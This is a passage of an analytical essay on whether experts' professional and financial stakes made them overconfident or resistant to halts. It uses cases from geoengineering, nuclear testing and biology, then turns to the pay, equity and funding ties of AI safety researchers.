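Two researchers whose geoengineering experiments ended kept their expertise and professional interest in the field, and found new funders. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, committed £56.8 million to 21 projects on cooling the climate, five of which included plans for small outdoor experiments. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer who had worked on SPICE's balloon, leads a project that would expose tiny amounts of mineral dust to the stratosphere and then recover them. Keith moved to the University of Chicago, where he leads a larger programme on climate engineering.

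Stardust, a company that former Israeli government physicists founded in 2023, has a much more obvious stake. It is developing a reflective particle, which it wants to patent, and a system for spraying it. Its investors include Lowercarbon Capital, an American venture fund, and Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its funding is about the same as that of ARIA's whole programme.

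The investors can expect little return unless governments pay for the technology, so the company cannot easily treat a decision not to use it as a success. Long and Scott had recommended public funding without patents for this reason. In December 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), which Kushnir wrote with Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector and two others, argued that engineered particles could help to build the measuring tools any decision would need. The argument may well be right. Acting on it would also give the company a use for its product before anyone had decided to deploy it, and that use could start the feedbacks McKinnon describes.

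### Have researchers become advocates of deployment?

In January 2022 a group of academics led by Frank Biermann, a scholar of environmental governance, launched a campaign for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. They asked governments to deny the technology public funding and patents, ban outdoor experiments and never deploy it. Hundreds of researchers signed. Jamieson wrote on the campaign's website that nobody had adequately addressed the issues he raised in 1996.

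More than 60 scientists, including the climate scientist James Hansen, published an open letter supporting research in February 2023. They opposed the restrictions Biermann wanted, but wrote that supporting research did not mean supporting use and that the uncertainties were still too large for deployment. Many of them were atmospheric scientists, whereas governance scholars had led the non-use campaign. As in the fight over red meat, each side's recommendation gave more authority to its own kind of expertise.

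Governments have not adopted the agreement. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked countries to hold back from geoengineering that might harm wildlife, but this was not binding. African environment ministers have since called for a non-use agreement. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert group on geoengineering, then withdrew the proposal because some countries wanted more information and others feared the group would make the technology look legitimate. Researchers' letters may have contributed to the deadlock, but states had their own reasons. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, are less pessimistic about the rules, having found many initiatives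 to govern the field, though mostly in rich countries.

People have long suspected the leading researchers of self-interest. In 2012 the Guardian criticised Keith and the climate scientist Ken Caldeira for taking outside money, holding stakes in companies with relevant technology and urging governments to fund more research. Legal Planet's *Geoengineering and Conflicts of Interest?* (2012) defended them on the ground that they wanted to study a last resort in case emission cuts proved insufficient. Both can be right, since a scientist who asks for research money has an interest in getting it whether or not he wants the technology used.

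Some researchers have resisted pressures in their own field. Alan Robock of Rutgers University has modelled stratospheric particles for almost twenty years, and is also known for his long lists of reasons why using them may be a bad idea. In 2025 Keith and Daniele Visioni publicly criticised the entry of for-profit companies such as Stardust. Academics have their own interest in opposing commercial rivals, but researchers who only wanted the technology deployed would probably have welcomed Stardust's $75 million.

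A good survey would compare people who work on solar geoengineering with climate scientists who know it equally well but have no career in it. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) comes closest. It surveyed 723 scientists and negotiators and found that those who expected severe damage worldwide were more opposed to geoengineering, while those who expected it in their own country were more supportive. Their views therefore varied with the damage they expected as well as with anything they might gain professionally.

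By late 2026 some experts had moved closer to advocacy. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist told the panel in September that solar geoengineering had no "showstopper" risks and should be a serious option for cooling the planet. In October more than 250 researchers, funders and campaigners met in Reykjavik for a summit on climate intervention. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the field as increasingly open but still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

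ARC, a philanthropic programme, organised the summit, and its leaders call the event a milestone in "field-building". Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, hoped that participants would agree on a shared agenda. According to ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit*, the sponsors were mostly philanthropic funders. This looks much like the constituency Jamieson predicted, and it formed largely without commercial money. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* reports that some people at the summit pressed to go faster with fewer constraints. DSG, which works on solar geoengineering governance, has a professional interest in more governance, but its founder, Shuchi Talati, does not oppose research. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, called for inclusive oversight as investment grew.

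Not everyone in this constituency wants deployment, and they may not have joined because of professional stakes. In 1996, Jamieson noticed that the people most worried about climate change tended to reject geoengineering, while those most interested in it tended to doubt there was a problem. That has changed. Joshua Elliott, who directs ARC, told Heatmap that "we are screwed" on any existing approach to the climate, and the United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. People who believe this have a good reason to look at geoengineering even if they gain nothing from it. Their concern came before their jobs in the field, so the field's growth is poor evidence that jobs changed anyone's mind.

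### Has the promise of technology delayed emission cuts?

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson studied a longer period in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020). They divide climate policy since the 1980s into five phases. In each phase, governments stated their goal differently, from stabilising the climate in general to keeping below a certain temperature, and new models and technologies made the goal appear achievable. Early promises involved nuclear power and efficiency. Later ones involved capturing carbon dioxide at power stations, then growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon, then removing it directly from the air. Solar geoengineering is among the most recent.

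The technologies mostly arrived late or on a small scale, but modellers kept assuming them. Carbon capture plants, for example, capture about 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.1% of the 37 billion or so tonnes the world emits from fossil fuels and industry. Those emissions are more than 60% higher than in 1990. McLaren and Markusson argue that the successive promises made it easier for politicians to put off cutting emissions.

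The pattern is close to what Dai fears, but it does not show what governments would have done without the promises. Cutting emissions is expensive and unpopular, so politicians might have found other excuses not to do it. Some promises also came true. Solar panels became so cheap that they are now one of the main ways of cutting emissions, and a government that ignored every optimistic engineer would have missed them. The confidence also often came through economic models, whose builders needed a cheap way to meet a target and may have had no stake in carbon capture.

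Experiments with members of the public mostly do not find that learning about geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz gave more than 650 Germans the chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about stratospheric particles spent more than the others, apparently because the idea frightened them. In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), however, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that the description matters. Americans became less supportive of emission cuts when the researchers presented geoengineering as a major solution.

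Overconfident experts would give this version of the message. Hearing geoengineering described as a risky and partial solution may do no harm, or may even help. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker have argued that research is the best defence against complacency, presumably because it exposes the flaws in an easy fix. That works only if researchers report the flaws as prominently as the benefits.

The experiments are also limited because they test members of the public, who do not set emission targets. Policymakers set them, and they face pressure from industries that want to keep selling fossil fuels. In a laboratory game run by Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, 2022), one player in each group acted as the policymaker and the others as citizens. The citizens kept contributing to cuts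 when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers wrongly expected them to contribute less, and so avoided using geoengineering even when it would have helped everyone. Fear of complacency caused the harm in this game, but the students playing policymakers did not face pressure from donors or elections.

### Which of the four steps hold?

People have clearly acquired stakes in solar geoengineering, and those stakes have grown quickly since 2024. The evidence that these stakes made them overconfident is weak. Many leading researchers still say they do not support deployment, and those who have become more favorable to it can cite the worsening climate as a reason. Nobody has asked the same researchers the same questions before and after they entered the field.

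Experts' confidence has reached governments to some extent, since ARIA is a government agency and Stardust is looking for government customers. But policymakers also hear from well-organised opponents, who won most of the early disputes. Researchers argued against a non-use agreement, but it would probably have failed anyway. In climate policy more generally, promises of technology accompanied delay, but fossil fuel producers contributed much more to that delay than the few hundred people who study solar geoengineering.

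Geoengineering is a fairly mild test of Dai's argument because its researchers mostly work outside the industry whose emissions they might offset, and oil companies rarely ask them whether it is safe to continue. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose systems they are trying to make safe, and their colleagues ask them before each release whether it is safe to go ahead.

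## When scientists were asked to stop, did their stakes decide the outcome?

Several American presidents, from Eisenhower to Clinton, tried to end nuclear testing, and scientists at the weapons laboratories had a lot to lose from a ban. Biologists have also had to decide whether to stop their own experiments, sometimes with no government involved. Some of these scientists resisted and some stopped voluntarily, so we can ask how much their stakes mattered.

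### The promise of a clean bomb

By 1957 nuclear tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and American and Soviet diplomats were discussing a suspension. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that a ban would cripple the commission's laboratories and lead their best scientists to drift away. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, record that the general in charge of the commission's weapons work also mentioned laboratory budgets. Strauss made a security argument too, that Moscow could order its scientists to stay at their posts, break the agreement and gain an advantage.

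On 25 May President Eisenhower nevertheless agreed to offer a twelve-month suspension of testing, which would then resume if the two sides had not agreed on inspections. He told Strauss he was confident the commission could keep its laboratories strong.

A month later Strauss brought the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills to the White House, where they had 45 minutes with President Eisenhower, according to Time. Lawrence and Teller had founded the newer of the two weapons design laboratories, at Livermore in California, and Mills ran its theoretical division. The three told Eisenhower that further tests could produce a completely "clean" hydrogen bomb. Most of the fallout from a hydrogen bomb comes from splitting heavy atoms (fission), so designers can reduce it by getting more of the energy from fusing light ones.

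The clean bomb was a proposed solution in Dai's sense. It would make the danger of fallout acceptable without ending testing, and only more testing could produce it. In a press statement that May, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) said it was already convinced that large nuclear weapons need not cause a widespread fallout hazard.

Eisenhower repeated the physicists' claim that fallout was already down to 4% of its original level. If half the energy of a ten-megaton bomb ordinarily came from fission, even 4% of its fallout would have equaled that of about 13 Hiroshima bombs (5,000 kilotons × 0.04 ÷ 15 ≈ 13).

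People at the laboratories knew that clean bombs had other drawbacks. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, from the historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites a calculation by Livermore's director, Herbert York, that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. York first sent it to the commission in October 1956, eight months before the White House meeting. The clean designs for the 1958 tests weighed six tons or more, far too heavy for the missiles the military was planning. Livermore was also working on a light missile warhead that would produce much more fallout. The neutrons from any fusion explosion would also make the surrounding earth and water radioactive.

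We can't tell whether Lawrence and Teller sincerely discounted these problems or left them out. Their message also reached the public in garbled form. Eisenhower told reporters that the scientists would want the Soviet Union to have the clean bomb once they had proved it. But outside the Oval Office, Teller had asked an aide to tell the president that sharing it was a bad idea.

### Why Eisenhower stopped the tests anyway

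The physicists impressed Eisenhower, but they did not change his policy. Nine days after the meeting, he told a press conference that the political benefits of a suspension justified some scientific disadvantage and that his offer still stood (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). His conditions were inspection and an eventual end to the production of bomb material. The talks failed that September, when Moscow rejected the West's wider proposals. Strauss and his physicists were part of a large opposition. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, military and civilian officials had opposed earlier proposals because they thought more advanced weapons were urgently needed.

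Late in 1957 Eisenhower turned to other scientists and set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Most of its members did not depend on a weapons laboratory. In April 1958 the committee advised him that a halt to testing would preserve an American technical lead for a few years. By July he expected to make a political decision soon. Greene (1958) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* that Eisenhower was inclined to tell the commission to add any tests it really needed to the series then under way. The United States exploded 77 devices that year, more than twice as many as the year before, and stopped at the end of October.

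The halt lasted 34 months. In March 1959 Teller, then Livermore's director, reported that it was too early to judge the effect on the laboratory, which was looking for ways to improve weapons without testing. When the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within about two weeks. Strauss had been wrong about how quickly a halt would cripple the laboratories, but he had a point about the Soviets, who had prepared a huge series of tests.

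Two of the people closest to Livermore changed their views in 1958. York left for a job in Washington, and Teller later complained that within two weeks York had changed his mind about what the laboratory should be doing. York's move allows a before-and-after comparison that the experiments on stakes could not make over a career, but it also brought him new colleagues and information, which may have changed his mind. Lawrence still had his laboratories when he joined the American delegation to technical talks with the Soviets in Geneva that summer. The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, was surprised to find Lawrence willing to accept one.

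### The laboratory directors and President Carter

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. This removed most of the fallout and let the laboratories continue testing. Jimmy Carter wanted to end underground tests as well. The heads of the two design laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, met him in 1978 for almost two hours.

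Agnew had no doubt that they "turned Carter around", as he told Mulkin in an interview, *The View from San Diego*, after he had left Los Alamos to run a nuclear company. He complained that officials now suspected him of wanting some material gain, whereas everyone knew that people at a national laboratory had nothing personal to gain. He counted money as an interest, but not the future of the institution where he had spent 35 years.

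Declassified papers show how the laboratory directors' opinion reached the White House. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* (1978) records why General David Jones told a White House committee that May that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed a test ban. He doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance, and the directors had said they could not stay confident in the weapons without testing. The committee decided to ask the directors about a treaty of limited length instead. *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant* reports that they preferred three years to anything longer, since a shorter treaty would delay the loss of expertise in weapons design.

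Carter wrote "ok" on instructions for negotiating a three-year treaty. The instructions survive as Brzezinski's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*. The directors had helped to reduce a permanent ban to a three-year one, but Carter had not abandoned it, contrary to what Agnew implied.

Their argument was serious. *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant* explained that the teams who fixed faults in old weapons kept up their skills by working on tests. Losing those skills would therefore hurt the country as well as the people who had them, and an outsider could not easily tell which harm worried a director more.

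Other people with the same expertise disagreed. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, and two other weapons scientists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, wrote to Carter that August that inspection and remanufacture could keep the weapons reliable without tests. In June 1978, the Federation of American Scientists cited a former laboratory head who described the laboratories as merely "massaging details". Members of Congress later asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to study the question, and he too concluded that the existing weapons did not need testing. Livermore's management argued in its own study, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, that testing was still needed.

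Bradbury and Mark had retired from Los Alamos, so the disagreement looks like one between people with and without a current stake. But Kidder agreed with them while still working at Livermore, and three or four dissenters are a small, self-selected sample.

### How much did the directors matter?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) records that the Chiefs had opposed a ban since March 1977, more than a year before the directors saw Carter. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, blames the failure on a combination of opposition from the Chiefs and the laboratories, doubts about verification, a sceptical Congress and the collapse of relations with Moscow. Carter also had other priorities. In January 1979 he secretly offered to help China with its underground tests, which State Department officials feared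 would undermine the ban.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any realistic chance of a test ban treaty. Carter could not get the Senate to ratify his agreement limiting nuclear missiles, so a test ban would probably have failed there too.

But these explanations overlap. The Chiefs cited the directors, and senators could cite both. Kincade noted in *Banning nuclear tests* that the debate had shifted from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether its own weapons would stay reliable. Seismologists outside the laboratories could answer the first question, but the laboratories were the main authority on the second and had the most to lose from the answer. Without their objections, Carter might have had a draft treaty to offer before relations with Moscow collapsed, though nobody can show that Moscow would have signed it.

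### Work that did not need explosions

Congress imposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and the United States carried out its last explosive test that September. The laboratories still wanted to test. Over the next few years, the Clinton administration built up a stockpile stewardship programme, which paid them to keep the existing weapons reliable without explosive tests. Scientists would take apart old warheads to check for ageing, X-ray mock explosions with no nuclear chain reaction, and simulate the rest on some of the world's fastest computers. Livermore also got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for studying fusion.

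The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year. It gave weapons designers hard new problems and a reason to stay, so a ban no longer threatened the laboratories' survival. In 1995 the directors accepted a complete test ban on condition that the government paid for stewardship and could withdraw from the treaty if it lost confidence in an important weapon. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the next year.

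Critics called the programme a bribe, and it did give the laboratories a stake in stewardship, but that stake was much easier to reconcile with a ban than a stake in testing. Stewardship also seems to have worked, since the laboratories vouched for the weapons every year for three decades without a test explosion. The directors' warning in 1978 looks too pessimistic, although the computers that stewardship needed did not exist then.

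Congress stopped the tests before the stewardship programme existed, so the new work helped the halt to last but did not cause it. The end of the Cold War had also removed the main reason for designing new weapons. Both facts matter to any use of stewardship as a model for AI.

### The Senate vote of 1999

Opponents of the treaty were collecting the laboratories' doubts well before the vote. In 1997 Senator Jon Kyl sent written questions about it to the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos. *Senate Hearing 105-267* includes their replies. When the directors testified in October 1999, Bruce Tarter of Livermore said he thought stewardship had an excellent chance of working but could not guarantee it. Paul Robinson, who ran Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, worried that other countries might get away with very small tests. Burr calls the laboratories' support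 lukewarm at best.

Party politics explains the Senate's rejection of the treaty better than the laboratories' testimony does. The vote was 48 to 51, which left the treaty 19 votes short of the 67 it needed if every senator took part. Warmer testimony might have persuaded a few senators, but hardly 19. Conservative Republicans had forced a vote before the administration had made a serious case, and 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone it.

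The directors' caution may also have been honest. Stewardship was only a few years old, and promising that it would work would have been the kind of overconfidence Dai fears. The directors' doubts gave senators a respectable reason for a vote that most would probably have cast anyway. The rejection did not restart testing, because presidents of both parties kept to the moratorium.

### Biologists who stopped themselves

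In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

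The signatories had a lot to lose. Berg had planned such an experiment himself and had postponed it after a colleague objected. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most useful version of the technique, signed too. As far as anyone knows, biologists around the world observed the request, although no law required them to.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead under safety rules. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to put off a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US government turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the dangers came to seem smaller than feared.

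Asilomar shows that scientists will interrupt exciting work when the danger is only a guess. But Berg's group asked for a pause of months rather than decades, and scientists could continue almost all of their work in molecular biology in the meantime. Many participants also had a professional reason to agree on rules, because they feared Congress would otherwise write stricter ones. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, arrived at Asilomar wanting the halt to end.

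Commercial stakes were only just appearing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg later warned that scientists should deal with such questions while most of them still work in public institutions, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

### Mirror bacteria

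Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each main type. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can make the opposite versions, and some biologists hoped one day to assemble a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should build one. Immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it. It might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no way to stop it spreading.

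Some of the authors were giving up their own goal. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell, and stopped after she and others examined the risks in detail. The group asked funders not to support work to make mirror bacteria. It included experts in immunology and ecology, who had no stake in mirror cells and knew more about what an escaped cell might do.

In 2025 the debate shifted from whether to make mirror bacteria to how far short of making them research should stop. Scientists discussed this in Paris in June and Manchester in September, and the organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, though its advice is not binding.

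The most disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, a machine that would make mirror proteins. It could speed up the search for drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has spent years trying to build one, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a long way off and that fear of them should not stop research on mirror molecules.

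Zhu has a larger stake in this step than almost anyone, and his position is what Dai's argument would predict. However, his view of the science is close to that of the 2024 paper, which put mirror bacteria at least a decade away and also supported protecting research on mirror-image drugs. Agreement has been harder to reach on ribosomes, where a limit would interrupt work already under way, than on mirror bacteria, which were only a distant ambition for most of the researchers who gave them up.

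### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 the flu researchers Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka each showed that a few mutations could let an H5N1 bird flu virus, or a hybrid carrying its key protein, spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012, the two men and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted about a year. They used the pause mainly to explain the benefits of the research and wait for governments to set safety conditions, and then many of them declared it over.

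The US government imposed its own pause on funding in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It covered experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous, and it lasted until December 2017. Many virologists opposed it, arguing that nature was already producing new viruses and that knowing which mutations to look for would help people spot a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines. They also complained that the pause was too broad. At first it covered work to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed for testing treatments, but officials later exempted some of it.

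The two sides gave very different estimates of the danger. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is lower than theirs by a factor of at least three million (33 billion ÷ 10,000).

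Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accident records from other laboratories, and Fouchier could fairly say that his was safer than most. But he reached his estimate by multiplying together the benefits of his precautions, which works only if the precautions fail independently, and one careless or dishonest person could defeat several at once. No laboratory's record could justify such confidence, and this is probably the clearest case in these disputes of overconfidence by a scientist with a stake. Lipsitch had a professional interest in safer ways of studying flu, but that could hardly explain such a large gap between their estimates.

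The government paused the funding despite the virologists' objections and ended the pause only after setting up a review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy. By then many people suspected that the Covid-19 pandemic had begun in a laboratory, and virologists had lost much of their influence over the decision.

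### Comparing the cases

| Case | What a halt would end | Other work available | How clear the danger was | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1957–58 | The laboratories' main way of checking designs | Some, but leaders feared staff would leave | Measurable fallout, disputed harm | Eisenhower and Moscow |
| Nuclear tests, 1977–80 | The same | Little that was planned or funded | Indirect, through the arms race | Carter, Moscow and the Senate |
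| Nuclear tests, 1992–99 | The same | A large, well-funded programme | Indirect | Congress and the president, then the Senate on the treaty |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment, for months | Nearly all of molecular biology | Speculative | The scientists |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | A distant goal | Mirror-image molecules and drugs | Theoretical, but widely accepted | Scientists and funders |
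| Enhanced viruses, from 2012 | The main work of a few laboratories | Safer virology, which some thought less informative | Disputed by a factor of millions | Scientists, then governments |

Scientists do not seem to need a clear danger to stop. Biologists stopped in 1974, when the danger was speculative. How much scientists stood to lose by stopping fits the pattern better. They gave up experiments readily when the halt was short or the goal distant, and when they had other work to do. They fought hardest when a lasting ban threatened the method on which their laboratory depended. But we can't separate the effects of these features with six cases, because the halts that required little sacrifice also came early, before much money or many careers were involved. Asilomar and mirror life are also famous partly because scientists agreed to stop, and there is no such record for fields in which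 nobody proposed a halt.

It also mattered who made the decision. A halt required people with a stake to accept it when scientists decided for themselves. When governments decided, the scientists' stakes could affect the outcome only through their advice, and politicians could seek advice from others. Eisenhower had his new science committee before he made his final decision. Bradbury and his colleagues wrote to Carter about two months after the directors had met with him.

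None of these cases shows that scientists' stakes alone blocked a halt the government wanted. Carter's test ban comes closest. The directors' objections helped weaken his proposal in the summer of 1978, and about eighteen months later Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. Experts who only delay an agreement may end up preventing it, because political openings can be short.

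## What stakes do AI safety researchers have, and have these shaped their work?

The directors of the weapons laboratories had one large stake, the survival of their institutions. AI safety researchers have more varied stakes, which depend on where they work and who pays them.

### Pay, shares and grants

Many of the best-known technical safety researchers work for the companies whose systems they are trying to make safe. The pay of around $1 million a year that MacAskill mentions includes equity, whose value depends on the company's growth and would probably fall if there were a pause. *AI #181*, a 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter, describes Anthropic as moving towards a stock-market listing. A listing would make its employees' shares easier to sell, so anyone worried about this particular stake could get rid of it.

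Researchers outside the AI companies often earn much less than those inside. In a reply to *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of the field, one outside researcher wrote that he could very likely earn ten times as much by helping to make AI more capable, but that he would rather stay alive.

Outside researchers mostly depend on grants, and several of the main funders have holdings in AI companies. In 2025 Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, looked briefly at four grantmakers and found financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was another early investor.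 Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause despite his shares in Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. One reader of Ngo's history imagined the company giving away $5 billion in a year, and expected the money to go to people who court its staff or already have status. Outside researchers who have never owned Anthropic shares may therefore still depend on the share price, because a fall would shrink the donations that could fund them.

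Some outside evaluators also take company money. In 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The case shows that a company's contract can prevent an evaluator from disclosing who is paying, although it is a poor example of a stake in a safety method because FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access.

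### Skills and credit

Some skills are useful only to people who can work with advanced models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk, because only those will show the interesting kinds of deception. If he is right, an early pause would stop the field just before its most productive years. His argument is a serious scientific one, but it also serves the professional interests of people who are good at experiments on large models.

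How much AI safety researchers would lose from a pause depends on what it covered. If governments stopped only the training of larger models, researchers could keep studying existing ones, and would have more time to do so before the next generation replaced them. A ban on most AI research would end many of their careers.

Researchers also get little credit for holding back. Jan Kulveit, who runs a research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published nothing about these ideas and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks a group that pursued them would have become larger and better known, while his had trouble keeping staff and raising money (its funding has since improved). He thinks people's beliefs shift until the rewarding job looks harmless or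 even helpful, and that they don't usually decide to do harm for money. Clever people, in his view, just find better justifications. This is very close to Dai's second step, but it is only Kulveit's impression of his colleagues.

### Do safety researchers really want safety?

Dickens wrote in 2025 that he found it hard to trust that people in AI safety really cared about safety. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with a concern for safety, but he believes they have greatly increased the danger. He pointed out that many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and often conclude that the best way to make AI safe is to do machine learning research. A pause or tight restrictions could take that work away. He asked whether researchers who oppose a pause do so for ethical reasons or because it would interfere with their careers.

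Dickens also described a more personal stake. Someone who hopes AI will greatly extend human life, and who puts the risk of catastrophe below about 25%, may gain from getting AI sooner even if everyone else's risk goes up. Some people had told him this was their motive. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has publicly said something similar. He supports faster development partly so that his older relatives can benefit, and he puts the chance that AI will be bad for humanity on balance at 15%. Dickens admired Sevilla's openness but guessed, without offering a count, that for every organisation as frank as Epoch at least three others were only pretending to care about the risk.

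Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, made a related charge against the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Carlsmith explained at length why he was joining even though he thought companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout" and his explanation "grade A cope", meaning an elaborate rationalisation.

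She may be right about his reasons, but her criticism would apply to almost any explanation a worried person gave for joining an AI company, so it cannot help us tell good reasons from bad ones. Carlsmith also fits Dai's argument poorly. He took a job at Anthropic while writing that its technology could end the human future, so he was hardly overconfident in its safety methods when he joined. It would be worth checking in five years whether his view has changed.

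Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, replied to Dickens that the conflicts of interest seemed real but that Dickens was misjudging people. Nanda said he knows many safety researchers at the AI companies, and that they openly worry that their team's work isn't focused enough on the worst risks. Some, he said, give up credit for work they think matters. He argued that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning jobs could find them elsewhere. He would be "completely shocked" if half of the colleagues he had in mind were not strongly motivated by reducing the risk. He thought it more reasonable to doubt senior leaders, whose incentives are messier.

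Unlike Dickens, Nanda sees these people at work. But he was answering a question about motives, and Dai's argument assumes good motives. A researcher who badly wants to prevent a catastrophe has an extra reason to hope her method will work.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also rejects explanations based on self-interest as "too glib". He argues that many people who worry about AI have turned down fortunes to work on safety for merely good pay, and that those who dismiss the danger still have a much greater interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He attributes the disagreement mainly to different assumptions. In the discussion under Dickens's post, for example, one participant guessed that Anthropic would have about a 10% chance of getting OpenAI and Google to coordinate if it really tried, and another put the chance at 1% or 2%. A person who believes the lower figure could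 doubt the value of pursuing a slowdown without having any stake in the outcome.

### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. In his history he argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI over the past decade while telling themselves and others that they were making it safer. These are his main examples:

| Company | Work | The safety case for it | What it led to |
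|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 | People needed a model that could discuss human values | The models behind ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | WebGPT, a model that browsed the internet | Looking things up would make models more honest | Much of ChatGPT's code |
| DeepMind | Gopher, its first large language model, and then Sparrow, a chatbot | Safety research needed larger models, and language models were a safer route to AGI | Methods that helped with Gemini |
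| Anthropic | A general-purpose assistant | Researchers needed a capable assistant to test alignment on | Claude |

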